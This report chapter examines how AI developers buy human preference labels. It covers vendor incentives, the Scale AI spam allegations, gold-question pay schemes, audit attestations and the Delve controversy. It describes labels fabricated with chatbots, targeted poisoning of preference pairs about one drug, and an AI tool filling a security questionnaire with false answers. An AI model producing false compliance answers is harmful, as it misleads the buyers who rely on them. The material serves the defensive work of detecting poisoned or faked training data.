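The developer (the principal) pays the vendor (the agent) for work whose quality depends on effort the developer can't see, which economists call a principal–agent problem. The developer can't tell from a file of labels whether a pharmacist compared two answers for six minutes or picked one after reading the first line. Honest annotators often disagree, so a careless label doesn't stand out.

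One result is moral hazard, in which the agent takes less care because someone else bears most of the loss. Adverse selection happens earlier, when the developer chooses a vendor. Vendors know how careful their annotators are, but the developer doesn't, so the developer may choose the lowest price, and vendors that pay for careful work lose the business. Limited liability means that an agent's losses are capped, either by the contract or by how much money the agent has. A $1 million penalty deters a firm that owns $100,000 no more than a $100,000 penalty does.

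Each added tier takes a margin. Suppose the developer in the illustrative purchase pays vendor B $12 per preference pair, and B pays D $9. D pays its annotators $60 an hour, so a careful six-minute judgment costs it $6. If D tells them to spend two minutes checking a chatbot's choice and then accept it, the cost falls to $2.

| Illustrative share of the price | Careful work | Shortcut | Shortcut, all 30,000 pairs |
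|---|---|---|---|
| B keeps | $3 | $3 | $90,000 |
| D keeps | $3 | $7 | $210,000 |
| D's annotators receive | $6 | $2 | $60,000 |
| Developer pays | $12 | $12 | $360,000 |

B earns nothing extra from the shortcut, but it has good reasons to stay silent if it finds out. Reporting the shortcut would reveal that B never told the developer about D, and B would probably have to refund the developer or redo the pairs. D's annotators know what happened but may fear losing the work. If D passed some pairs to another firm, that firm would take its own margin, leaving less money for the labeling, and one more company would lose money if the shortcut were discovered.

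### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

One example comes from Scale AI. Blum's *Internal docs*, a 2025 investigation for the business magazine Inc., reported that unqualified contractors had flooded Scale's work on Google's Gemini models with shoddy submissions. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* describes Inc.'s findings in more detail. The project, called Bulba Experts, needed specialists in many fields. According to Scale's internal documents, contributors between March 2023 and April 2024 submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT.

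Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid because Scale couldn't catch them all, and that some of those it caught came back using a VPN. A former manager who reviewed submissions said that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them, and that Scale's staffing team once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group. Staff were told in internal memos to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela, and supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect AI-written text.

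Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, called the story full of inaccuracies and said that "we had clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery, according to ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025). Both accounts could be right, because he was describing the data Scale delivered, while most of Inc.'s evidence is about what contributors submitted. Inc. only raised the question of whether Google had received bad data.

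The documents are stronger evidence than the interviews, since former contractors may hold grudges and the figure of 800 rests on one person's memory. Together they make a convincing case that Scale had a serious spam problem, but they don't establish how much spam reached Google. That would require examining the delivered batches, and neither company has published such a check.

If Scale did pay for spam and then discard it, the company had to pay again for a replacement. A vendor in that position saves money by letting doubtful items through. Stricter detection can also shut out honest workers.

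### Base pay and a bonus

A developer can't tell from a trained model's performance which annotators were careless, because training mixes the work of many people, often with AI-generated data. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) therefore study a payment scheme based on inspecting some of each annotator's work. The company announces a base payment and a bonus, and the annotator decides how much effort to make. The company then inspects *n* items, estimates the annotator's effort from them, and pays the bonus if the estimate clears a pass mark.

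The pay scheme must satisfy two conditions. The participation constraint requires that annotators expect to be at least as well off taking the job as turning it down, given the pay and the effort involved. The incentive constraint requires that the effort the company wants is also the effort that leaves annotators best off, since that is what they will choose.

The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose an annotator earns a $200 bonus for getting at least 85 of 100 inspected items right.

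| Annotator's accuracy | Chance of earning the bonus | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Over 99.9% | $200 |
| 90% | 96% | $192 |
| 85% | 57% | $114 |

Letting accuracy slip from 95% to 90% costs the annotator only $8 on average, so anyone who values the saved effort at more than that will do it. Slipping further to 85% costs another $78. Annotators will therefore tend to aim a little above the pass mark. The company could raise the pass mark to 93, but an annotator with 95% accuracy would then fail about 13% of the time through bad luck. Annotators who dislike risk will want higher pay to accept that chance.

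Liu and colleagues measure how much this costs the company compared with an ideal in which it could see effort directly. They prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result can shrink at a rate of Θ(1/√(*n* log *n*)), where *n* is the number of inspected items, and that the company's shortfall from the ideal shrinks at least that fast. Θ means that, for large *n*, the variance stays between two constant multiples of the expression. At that rate, going from 100 inspected items to 400 cuts the shortfall by about 56%, though the formula doesn't give the amount in dollars.

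If annotators' effort were fixed, the chance of a wrong verdict would fall exponentially with the number of items, and a few hundred items would make the test almost perfect. The improvement is much slower because annotators adjust their effort in response to the test. They can safely aim closer to the pass mark when the company measures their effort more precisely.

An earlier paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also examined pay that rises in proportion to the score. The shortfall then shrinks as 1/*n*, so going from 100 items to 400 cuts it by 75%. No other form of payment can improve on that rate. The later paper cautions that proportional pay gives the company less control over where an annotator's effort ends up.

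Both papers model a company and a single annotator who dislikes risk. A large vendor with many contracts may care only about its average profit. *How Humans Help LLMs* shows that with such a vendor, a developer can reach the ideal even if it inspects few items, by paying a fixed sum plus a reward that rises steeply with the score. But the fixed sum may have to be negative, so a vendor with a bad score would owe the developer money. Limited liability could make that debt unenforceable against a small firm like D.

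### Choosing gold questions

The inspected items can be gold questions, which have known answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the answers must be certain and that the questions must look like ordinary items. If thoughtful people would split evenly over a pair, a "wrong" answer is not evidence of low effort, and the company would be docking an annotator's pay for an opinion. If annotators can recognize gold questions, they can answer those carefully and rush the rest.

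Liu and colleagues selected suitable pairs by taking those that an existing reward model labeled with the highest confidence. On most of the six public preference datasets they tested, the model's labels matched the existing ones for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence. The researchers suggest that human experts then check the selection. The experts should also add harder questions, because a pair that is easy for a reward model is probably easy for a chatbot. Easy gold questions would catch random clicking but might miss D's shortcut.

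*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), a guide that came out of a workshop with more than 30 experienced project managers at Bloomberg, recommends making at least 5% of items gold questions and replacing them regularly. Annotators who compare notes could spot questions that keep coming back. In the illustrative purchase, 5% of D's pairs would be 1,500 gold questions, or 25 for each of its 60 annotators. Liu and colleagues suggest between a few tens and a hundred, and warn that having too few makes the system easier for annotators to attack. The developer should insert the questions itself, since a vendor that holds the answer key can share it.

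Liu and colleagues tested gold questions on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. They asked 90 people to choose the safer of two chatbot answers in each of nine tasks, two of which were checks. For 45 people, the checks were ordinary-looking gold questions. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an instruction to select a particular answer. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both checks right.

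| Type of check | Accuracy on other tasks, if they passed | Accuracy on other tasks, if they failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Questions with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions were better at separating careful annotators from careless ones, but the advantage of 4.1 points amounts to less than a third of one question per person, and the paper reports no test of whether chance could explain it. The experiment supports using realistic gold questions to identify good annotators, but it doesn't show how well they motivate people. It also can't show that the bonus made anyone work harder, since both groups had the same bonus.

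### Expert checks and repeated questions

A developer without enough gold questions can have an expert relabel some of each annotator's pairs. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculates how many pairs the expert would need to check to tell careful annotators from careless ones. On three of four public datasets, even an expert who knew exactly how people's preferences would divide on every pair would need to check 100 to 500 pairs per annotator. D's annotators judged an average of 500 pairs each, so the expert would have to redo between a fifth and all of their work. On the fourth dataset, where most pairs had a clear winner, far fewer were enough.

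The paper's alternative is self-consistency monitoring, in which annotators label some pairs a second time to check whether they choose the same answer. In the paper's model, the chance that the two labels agree is ½ + *η*(1 − *δ*)/2, where *η* is the share of pairs the annotator judges carefully and *δ*/2 is the chance that a careful judgment changes the second time. If *δ* is 0.02, an annotator who is always careful gives the same label twice 99% of the time. The rate falls to about 89% for someone who is careful on 80% of pairs, and to 50% for someone who always guesses.

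This is cheaper than hiring experts and doesn't penalize unusual opinions. However, the model assumes that careless annotators choose at random. An annotator who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, and a chatbot could be nearly as consistent. Repeated questions help catch tired or distracted people but would be a poor way to catch D.

### What would deter D

D's shortcut saves $4 on each of 30,000 pairs, or $120,000. Assume that D keeps this money whether or not the developer detects the shortcut, and that detection costs it an amount *L*, which includes lost payments, damages and lost future business. The shortcut is then profitable on average if:

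$120,000 > chance of detection × *L*

If the chance of detection is 20%, *L* must exceed $600,000 to make the shortcut unprofitable on average. D earns only $270,000 for the pairs, so even if it lost the whole payment, more than $330,000 would have to come from damages or lost future business. A developer that doesn't know about D can't threaten to stop hiring it. If the contract caps D's liability at $300,000 and D has nothing else to lose, the chance of detection must exceed 40%.

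| Most that D can lose | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| $600,000 | Over 20% |
| $300,000 | Over 40% |
| $150,000 | Over 80% |
| $120,000 or less | No chance is high enough |

D acts on its own estimate of these chances, which may differ from the developer's. Secret inspections can catch shortcuts without deterring them, so the developer should tell vendors that it uses gold questions and rechecks work, without identifying the items. A cautious firm might behave honestly at lower odds of being caught than the table suggests. A firm close to bankruptcy would soon have nothing to lose, so it might take shortcuts even at higher odds.

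The calculation also assumes that D uses the chatbot on every pair or on none. If D used it on only a tenth of the pairs, it would save $12,000, and its gold-question scores might fall too little to notice. Like the annotator who aims just above the pass mark, D might keep its cheating to a level that the developer can't distinguish from ordinary error.

### Ways to pay a vendor

With a fixed price per item, every minute D saves becomes profit. Tseng and colleagues warn that this pricing may encourage speed, while a flat rate with quality measures may encourage better work. But paying per item is easy to audit and may be good enough for simple labels with clear answers.

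Under an hourly rate, D gains by rushing only if it exaggerates its hours, for example by billing six minutes for a two-minute judgment to make the same $4. The developer therefore needs time records from a tool it runs itself, but detailed monitoring creates a confidentiality risk. Workers for Scale AI told The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* that software called Hubstaff constantly monitored them and could take screenshots of the websites they visited. A source at Scale said the company used it to pay people accurately, not to actively monitor them. Screenshots taken during labeling could also contain the developer's prompts, giving a thief another place to find them.

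The developer should also ask whether annotators are paid for the time they spend learning the instructions, because those who aren't have a good reason to skim them. According to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, Outlier, one of Scale's platforms, advertised UK work below the minimum wage of £12.21 an hour and said that rates could be even lower during onboarding. AlgorithmWatch reports that the onboarding rate could be zero.

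A bonus for high gold-question scores lets the vendor share in the benefit of careful work, but it has to reach the people who decide how the work is done. If the developer pays the bonus to B but B pays D a fixed price, D's profit from the shortcut doesn't change. If D docks its annotators' wages for failed gold questions, the annotators lose money because of a two-minute limit that D imposed.

A clawback lets the developer take back money after it finds bad work. But it is hard to collect from a small firm that has already spent the money, so it is safer to hold back part of the price until the checks are finished. Holding back 25% of the $360,000 for D's pairs would put $90,000 of B's money at risk, which is B's whole margin on the pairs. B would then have a reason to check D's work before delivering it. But honest small vendors need cash to pay their annotators, and a long delay could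 drive them out of the market.

Heavy penalties can also discourage a vendor from reporting its own failures. Suppose B discovers D's shortcut after delivery. If B reports it, B must refund the full $360,000, whereas staying silent with a 20% chance of detection has an expected loss of $72,000. The developer could promise a smaller penalty for prompt reporting, and any penalty below $72,000 would make reporting cheaper for B on average. The developer would then bear most of the cost of new labels, but it could remove the bad ones before training on them.

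The developer could instead penalize concealment more heavily. If B would lose $1 million if caught hiding the problem, its expected loss from silence would be $200,000. B would do better to report the shortcut and pay $180,000 for other annotators to judge the pairs properly, at $6 a pair.

Leniency goes too far if D loses nothing by reporting, because D could then take shortcuts on every order and confess only when detection looked likely. A firm that reports its own misconduct should escape the penalty but give back what it saved, which in D's case is $120,000. B didn't profit from the shortcut, so it would have nothing to give back. Annotators need protection too, since they usually learn of shortcuts before B does.

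### Someone else's money

These payment schemes work only if a supplier stands to lose more by cheating the developer than anyone else would pay it to cheat. Suppose a competitor offers D $500,000 to switch the labels on 2,000 pairs, or 1% of the order's preference data. If D can lose at most $300,000, it comes out $200,000 ahead even if the developer is certain to catch it.

A saboteur is also less likely to be detected. *How Humans Help LLMs* models an annotator as equally careful on every pair, so a sample represents the rest. But a saboteur can work carefully on everything except the targeted pairs. If those pairs all concern one brand of painkiller, gold questions about other subjects won't expose the attack. Asking the same questions twice won't either, because someone following a rule will give the same wrong answer both times. The saboteur may even earn the quality bonus, and could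 be promoted for a good record to reviewer, with power over other people's labels.

A developer can't withhold payment from an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. But a vendor that discovers the intruder's changes must choose, as B did, between admitting to bad data and hoping nobody notices. Treating vendors leniently when they report problems promptly can therefore help a developer learn of sabotage that no penalty would have prevented.

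## What security certificates and questionnaires show about labels

Before choosing a vendor, a developer asks each candidate for evidence of its security, usually an attestation and a completed security questionnaire. An attestation is an outside auditor's report or certificate about a firm's controls, which are measures that prevent or catch failures, such as requiring a second code at login.

Accountants and standards bodies wrote the rules for security certificates and questionnaires with companies such as cloud hosts in mind. Those companies store or process their customers' data, whereas a labeling vendor also creates data. An auditor can confirm that no outsider could reach a pair of answers about warfarin and still not know whether a pharmacist ever read them.

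### SOC 2

SOC 2 is the usual attestation for American companies that handle other firms' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets its rules. An accounting firm examines the vendor's controls and gives its opinion in a signed report, which the vendor shows to customers in confidence.

The AICPA's criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security, which concerns unauthorized access to systems and data, is compulsory. Processing integrity is the closest to label integrity. It means that a system processes data completely, accurately, on time and with authorization. A vendor can leave it out and still advertise a SOC 2 report. The website of Delve, a startup that sells software for passing security audits, lists a report that covers security, availability and confidentiality. A buyer who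 doesn't know the other two categories would not see that processing integrity and privacy are missing.

For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges the design of the vendor's controls as of one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months. Type 2 is much better evidence, but it covers only a past period, and Corporate Compliance Insights warns against reading it as a guarantee of security.

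If a control fails a test, the auditor lists the failure as an exception. The overall opinion can still be clean if the auditor decides that other controls make up for the failure, so a buyer who reads only the opinion will miss the exception. The report also lists complementary user entity controls, which customers must carry out themselves, such as telling the vendor when an employee with a login leaves.

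A vendor may depend on another firm's controls to keep its promises to customers. The AICPA calls such a firm a subservice organization. Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests that firm's controls too. Under the carve-out method, the vendor describes what the other firm does and lists the controls it assumes the firm has, but the auditor doesn't test them. Vendors commonly carve out the big cloud companies, which have SOC 2 reports of their own. A vendor can also carve out a subcontractor that supplies its labelers.

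### A report with D carved out

Suppose vendor B sends the developer a SOC 2 Type 2 report with a clean opinion. The entries below are hypothetical.

| Part of the report | What B or its auditor wrote | What the developer should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's opinion | Clean for security and confidentiality, October 1 to March 31 | Processing integrity is missing, and so is everything since March |
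| System description | Excludes controls at a cloud host and at "a provider of supplementary labeling services" | Another firm labels data, and the auditor didn't examine it |
| Assumed controls | The labeling provider vets its staff and limits their access | Nobody tested this |
| Customer controls | Customers check the accuracy of labels on receipt | B has made label quality the customer's job |
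| Test results | 2 of 25 departed workers still had logins after B's 24-hour limit | Old accounts might be open to thieves or to D's annotators |

The report does not name D, because B can describe a carved-out service without identifying the firm that provides it. The developer can still find D by searching the report for "subservice", "carve-out" and "complementary", then asking B which firm provides the labeling and how much of the order it handled. The answer could also explain the 7,500 hours of work that B's declared staff could not have done.

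The exception about old logins is also worth asking B about. Two failures in 25 is 8%, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 26%. B should be able to say how many people left during the period, how many kept their logins, and whether anyone used them.

The developer would have learned less if B had hidden D from its auditor. B might also have classed D as an ordinary supplier, because B's own reviewers checked D's work, and left it out of the description. If D's annotators logged in through B's accounts, the auditor would have seen 50 well-managed accounts with strong passwords. So a report that doesn't mention a subcontractor is poor evidence that none exists.

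If B had chosen the inclusive method, the developer would know whether D managed its logins well, but not whether D's annotators were letting a chatbot choose the better answer. The method also requires D's cooperation and reveals D's role to B's customers, so a secretive vendor has reason to prefer a carve-out.

### Adding processing integrity

A vendor could reasonably object that a fuller SOC 2 report, one that includes the processing-integrity criteria, does cover labels. Those criteria call for controls over a system's inputs, processing, outputs and storage, and a labeling vendor could make these controls demanding. Its software could compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, when a reviewer approves a batch, then compute it again at export and block the file if the two differ. The vendor could also forbid reviewers to approve their own work and have a separate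 team relabel 2% of all items.

If an auditor tested those controls for six months and found no exceptions, the developer would have good evidence that exports were not edited and some evidence that reviewers were honest. No other common attestation provides evidence as strong on either point.

But the vendor chooses the controls, so another vendor's report could include processing integrity and list little more than an alert for failed uploads. The developer has to read the controls to tell the two reports apart.

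A label can also be processed accurately and still be wrong. If D's annotators accept whatever a chatbot picks, the software can record, approve and deliver exactly what they entered, and the hashes will match. Only the independent relabeling could expose the problem, and only if the second team does the work properly.

Auditors also test samples. If the vendor made 500 exports during the period and someone altered 10 of them after approval, an auditor who examines 25 at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the 10. An operator with enough access could replace both the file and its stored hash, so the auditor should check who can change the hashes.

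### ISO 27001

ISO/IEC 27001:2022 is the main international standard for information security management systems. A certification body audits how a firm identifies security risks, chooses controls and checks that they work. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. Customers usually see only the certificate, which contains no test results.

A certificate covers only the offices and activities in its scope. B's certificate could cover the engineers who build its platform and leave out everyone who labels data, so the developer should compare the scope with its own map of who does the work.

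It should also ask for the Statement of Applicability. In this document, a firm lists the controls it has chosen and why, says whether it has put them in place, and justifies leaving out any of the 93 in the standard's Annex A. Four of those controls concern suppliers:

| Control | What the firm should do |
|---|---|
| 5.19 | Have a process for managing the security risks that suppliers bring |
| 5.20 | Agree security requirements with each supplier |
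| 5.21 | Manage risks in the supply chain for information and communications technology |
| 5.22 | Monitor suppliers' security and manage changes in their services |

If B applies these controls properly, it has a file on D containing their agreement and a record of B's checks. The developer can ask to see B's supplier list and the file for every firm that handles labels. But the four controls don't require B to tell a customer that D exists, and an auditor who samples B's suppliers might not pick D.

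ISO defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, which appears to cover false labels. But the controls in Annex A mostly protect information from people who should not be able to change it, and an annotator who enters a wrong answer is using access the job requires.

### Standards for AI and data quality

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 applies the same kind of management system to organizations that develop, provide or use AI. Under its data controls, a firm sets quality requirements, records where its data came from and documents how it prepared the data. A certified labeling vendor should be able to show the developer a written definition of an acceptable label and a history for a sample item. But the vendor chooses its own quality requirements, so the certificate doesn't establish that its labels are accurate.

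The ISO/IEC 5259 series, published from 2024 on, covers data quality for analytics and machine learning. Part 2 defines ways to measure quality, Part 3 sets requirements for managing it, and Part 4 gives guidance on the process, including how training data is labeled. A developer could use the series to specify what it is buying, and a vendor that followed it would probably produce fewer careless labels.

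Both standards help more against careless work than against deceit. A vendor might have good labeling instructions and still send half the work to D, or employ a reviewer who follows the procedure on every item except those about one particular painkiller. If someone fabricates the quality records along with the labels, the documentation will look better than an honest vendor's.

### Questionnaires

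Buyers can use two standard questionnaires instead of writing their own questions. Shared Assessments, an industry group, publishes the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG) in long and short versions. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ). Version 4.0 of the CAIQ has 261 questions, which a vendor answers yes, no or not applicable. Vendors can post their CAIQ answers in a public registry.

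Security certificates and questionnaires mostly cover access, encryption, incident response and similar matters. A labeling vendor can hold a certificate and answer a questionnaire truthfully without explaining who can overrule an annotator or how it detects invented labels. Both help a buyer compare vendors quickly, and a false written answer can help the buyer in a later dispute.

There is little evidence about how accurate the answers are, but one company reportedly sent false ones. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), a pseudonymous post by an employee of a former Delve client, describes how Delve's AI tool filled in about 70% of a questionnaire from one of the client's customers, drawing on template policies that the client had adopted but not put into practice. Its answers included false statements that the client managed its employees' devices centrally, had undergone a 200-hour penetration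 test (a simulated attack by hired testers) and regularly rehearsed restoring its backups. According to the post, the client knew these answers were false and said nothing.

The answers failed only when buyers asked for the documents behind them. The client had no penetration-test report to send, and it lost several deals while trying to do the missing work. Other buyers had not opened its SOC 2 report. A single anonymous company's experience can't show how common such answers are. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, replied to the post in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He cites the 70% as proof that Delve's AI works but does not address whether the answers were true.

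### Five failures

The ratings below are judgments about what a developer could learn from each document, given an honest auditor, a Type 2 report and an ISO certificate whose scope includes the annotators.

| Failure | SOC 2, security only | SOC 2 with processing integrity | ISO 27001 | SIG or CAIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Good evidence, with test results | Good evidence, with test results | Some, without test results | The vendor's word |
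| Undeclared subcontractor | Only if the vendor told its auditor | Only if the vendor told its auditor | Only if the developer sees the supplier list | The vendor's word |
| Dishonest reviewer | Very little | Some, if another team rechecks reviewed items | Very little | Very little |
| Edited export | Some, on who has permission to edit | Good, if the vendor compares exports with approved labels | Some, on who has permission to edit | Very little |
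| Fabricated labels | None | A little, if someone independently relabels items | None | None |

An auditor can confirm that staff need a second code to log in, but that check doesn't cover every credential that can be stolen. The LiteLLM malware copied keys that programs were already using, and many such keys need no second code. The developer should ask whether the auditor tested the security of keys held by software as well as people's passwords.

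The last row is the most worrying for a developer that buys labels. Security attestations cover who can access the data, but the annotators and managers who fabricate labels are all authorized to access it.

### The allegations against Delve

An attestation is worth even less if the auditor did not test anything. Delve, founded in 2023, reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The start-up promised to get companies through security audits in days. In December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of its clients, claiming that an open spreadsheet had exposed their confidential audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent. DeepDelver published a longer accusation in March 2026, with links to the files.

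The files included 494 SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver found the same sentence about scanning devices in 493 of them and the same ungrammatical sentence about security policies in 492. In all 259 Type 2 reports, the same four controls had gone untested. Three were untested supposedly because no client had suffered a security incident, changed key personnel significantly or lost a customer whose data it had to delete. The fourth, having cyber insurance, supposedly went untested because no cyber incident had occurred, although an auditor can test it by looking at the insurance policy.

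In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denies faking evidence or issuing reports. It says that licensed, independent auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, that its prefilled documents are only templates, and that clients using a standard set of controls will naturally have similar reports. Delve had earlier told customers that no two audit reports were the same.

Templates could explain the shared descriptions and grammar mistakes, especially since DeepDelver estimates that two audit firms handled over 99% of recent clients. But they don't explain the identical results well. If each of the 259 companies independently had a 90% chance of getting through its period without a significant change in key personnel, the chance that all of them did would be 0.9²⁵⁹, or about 1 in 700 billion. Even at 99% per company, it would be only 7%.

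Delve's best defense is that the files were drafts, which it says clients edit before auditors test the controls and issue the final report. If the auditors replaced the prewritten results with their own, the drafts prove little. But according to DeepDelver, some drafts contained test results and a favorable conclusion before the client had described its own company. DeepDelver also accuses auditors of signing the same template. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports would show whether the auditors replaced the results.

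DeepDelver is an anonymous former customer who admits misleading buyers, so the post's claims about motives deserve caution. The files are stronger evidence because others can check them, and Delve has acknowledged that the spreadsheet is its own. Delve first blamed human error for making the spreadsheet public. Kaushik later wrote that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretenses, copied the spreadsheet and used it for a smear campaign. Both explanations could be true without the reports being genuine.

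Kaushik also apologized, writing that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve dropped some audit firms, stopped using automation involved in audits and offered free new audits. An innocent company might take the same steps to calm its customers. The startup accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Selin Kocalar, Delve's other founder, described this as parting ways. There is strong evidence that Delve supplied ready-made test results in drafts. It is plausible, but less certain, that auditors routinely signed those drafts without testing.

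### The link to LiteLLM

The Mercor breach began with LiteLLM, software for which Delve had twice obtained security certification. LiteLLM publicly dropped Delve soon after the attack, according to Digital Today, which cited a TechCrunch report of March 30, 2026. LiteLLM then repeated the certification process with Vanta, which competes with Delve, and an independent auditor, and now has a new SOC 2 Type 2 report, according to its post *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

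The Texas suit over the breach names Delve, but Mercor has said it was not a Delve customer. Mercor is connected to Delve through its software supplier, so a developer could have studied Mercor's own attestations carefully without coming across Delve.

It is also unclear whether a rigorous audit would have stopped the attack. A good auditor might have objected to the way LiteLLM stored its publishing passwords. But an auditor tests the controls a company lists, so LiteLLM could have passed an honest audit that did not cover pinned versions.

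### Checking the report itself

The developer should get the complete SOC 2 report and confirm it with the accounting firm, using contact details it finds independently. The developer can also check the firm's license and ask for its latest peer review, in which other accountants assess the quality of its work. Delve now lets clients request an engagement letter from their auditor to show buyers. The letter is evidence that the client hired an auditor, but not of what the auditor tested.

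Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests asking what has changed since the audit and being suspicious of reports of zero incidents across many companies. A developer with several vendors can compare their reports. Shared descriptions of controls are normal, but identical test results from supposedly separate examinations need an explanation.

A low price is another clue that a certificate may be unreliable. Delve cut its quote to DeepDelver's company from $15,000 to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and the 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, warns company boards about firms that sell cheap, easy SOC audits. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may be liable, which gives buyers their own reason to be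 careful.

### Evidence about label integrity

To assess label integrity, the developer needs records of the vendor's actual work. It should ask for them before signing a contract and choose the projects, dates and items itself, because a vendor that makes the selection can prepare a clean example. Other customers' data will be confidential, so the vendor may have to hide an item's text and show only its history. Alternatively, the developer can pay for a small trial project.

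| Question for the vendor | Evidence to request | Answer that should worry the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get into the project, including through software keys? | A current list of accounts and keys, with each one's permissions and last use | A policy document without a list |
| Which firms label or review data? | The supplier list, plus recent labeling invoices and payroll totals for the same project | "We use trusted partners" |
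| Who can overrule an annotator, and who checks that person? | Original and final labels for one project, with the share each reviewer changed | The software keeps only the final label |
| Could anyone edit a file between approval and delivery? | A live demonstration that traces delivered items back to their first labels | A spreadsheet that the vendor prepared beforehand |
| How do you know that people did the work? | Working times, gold-question results, and the file on the last annotator caught inventing labels | "That has never happened here" |

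A vendor that has caught someone inventing labels may be safer than one that claims a perfect record, since spam and pasted chatbot answers are common enough that the vendor of any large project should have found some. The developer should ask how the vendor noticed, how many items were affected and whether it told the customer.

Small vendors may have no security attestation, because audits are expensive and annotation margins can be thin. A developer that rejects them all could end up with a larger vendor that subcontracts to the same small firms without the developer's knowledge. If a 20-person firm of pharmacists lets the developer trace any item to the person who wrote it, that is better evidence about its labels than a clean SOC 2 report. The developer would still have to examine the firm's security, and might need to have the pharmacists work only on the developer's platform.

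## Writing the contract: subcontractors, flow-down clauses and audits

The developer has a contract with vendor B, and B has one with subcontractor D. Under the rule of privity, a contract normally gives rights and duties only to the parties who made it. If one of D's annotators posts the developer's prompts online, the developer can claim against B but usually has no contract claim against D. It might sue D for misusing trade secrets, but that claim wouldn't cover careless labels. B could sue D, but doing so would reveal that B had hidden D from the developer.

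The developer therefore has to reach D through B. It usually does this with a flow-down clause, which requires a vendor to impose the same duties on its subcontractors. The developer can also require B to include rights for the developer in D's contract, which many legal systems allow, or have D sign a short agreement with the developer. All three methods depend on B being honest about whether it uses D.

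Contract clauses that control access can prevent leaks. For example, a contract can require that the developer issue every login and that the vendor name each subcontractor before its staff receive one. A subcontractor the vendor has not named may then never see a prompt. A damages clause compensates the developer after a leak but does not recover the prompts.

### Models in existing law

Three sets of rules already deal with hidden subcontractors. The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers personal data, such as pictures of people in their homes. A company that handles such data for a customer needs the customer's prior written authorization to bring in a subcontractor. If the authorization is general, the company must announce any addition or replacement so that the customer can object, according to the UK's text of the same article,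 *Controller and processor*. The subcontractor takes on the same data-protection duties by contract, and the company that hired it remains fully liable for its performance, according to GDPR Local's *What is a sub-processor under GDPR*. A made-up question about warfarin contains no personal data, so the GDPR wouldn't stop B from sending it to D.

The EU has stricter rules for banks and other financial firms under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) applies when a technology supplier subcontracts services that support a financial firm's critical or important functions. The supplier must be able to identify every subcontractor that provides such services, and each subcontractor must give the financial firm the same rights of access, inspection and audit as the supplier does. The financial firm remains responsible for its own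 compliance, even if it relied on the supplier's assessment of a subcontractor.

The third model is DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in American defense contracts that protects sensitive but unclassified information (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). Contractors must copy the clause into any subcontract that involves such information and may change only the names of the parties. The copied clause includes this requirement, so it also binds each subcontractor, down to the last tier.

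| Model | What it covers | How a new subcontractor comes in | What passes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 28 | Personal data handled for someone else | Specific approval, or notice with a chance to object | The same data-protection duties |
| DORA subcontracting rules | Technology services behind important functions of financial firms | Notice, then approval or no objection within a set period | Security standards, reporting duties and the customer's audit rights |
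| DFARS 252.204-7012 | Protected US defense information | The clause has no approval step | The entire clause, unaltered |

None of the three would normally apply to the illustrative purchase, but the developer can borrow from all of them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act regulates supply contracts for high-risk AI systems, such as software that analyzes job applications. Under *Article 25*, paragraph 4 (AI Act Service Desk), the provider of a high-risk system and a third party that supplies services or components for it must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The rule exempts companies that publish tools or components under a free and open-source license, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model.

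Labeling probably counts as one of these services, because Recital 88 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, mentions companies that supply services for training and retraining models. A company buying labels for a hiring tool would then need a written agreement with its data vendor. But training a general-purpose chatbot doesn't by itself make a developer the provider of a high-risk system. If a customer builds a hiring tool on the developer's model, the developer is more likely to be the supplier. Article 25(4) therefore probably requires nothing of B in the illustrative purchase.

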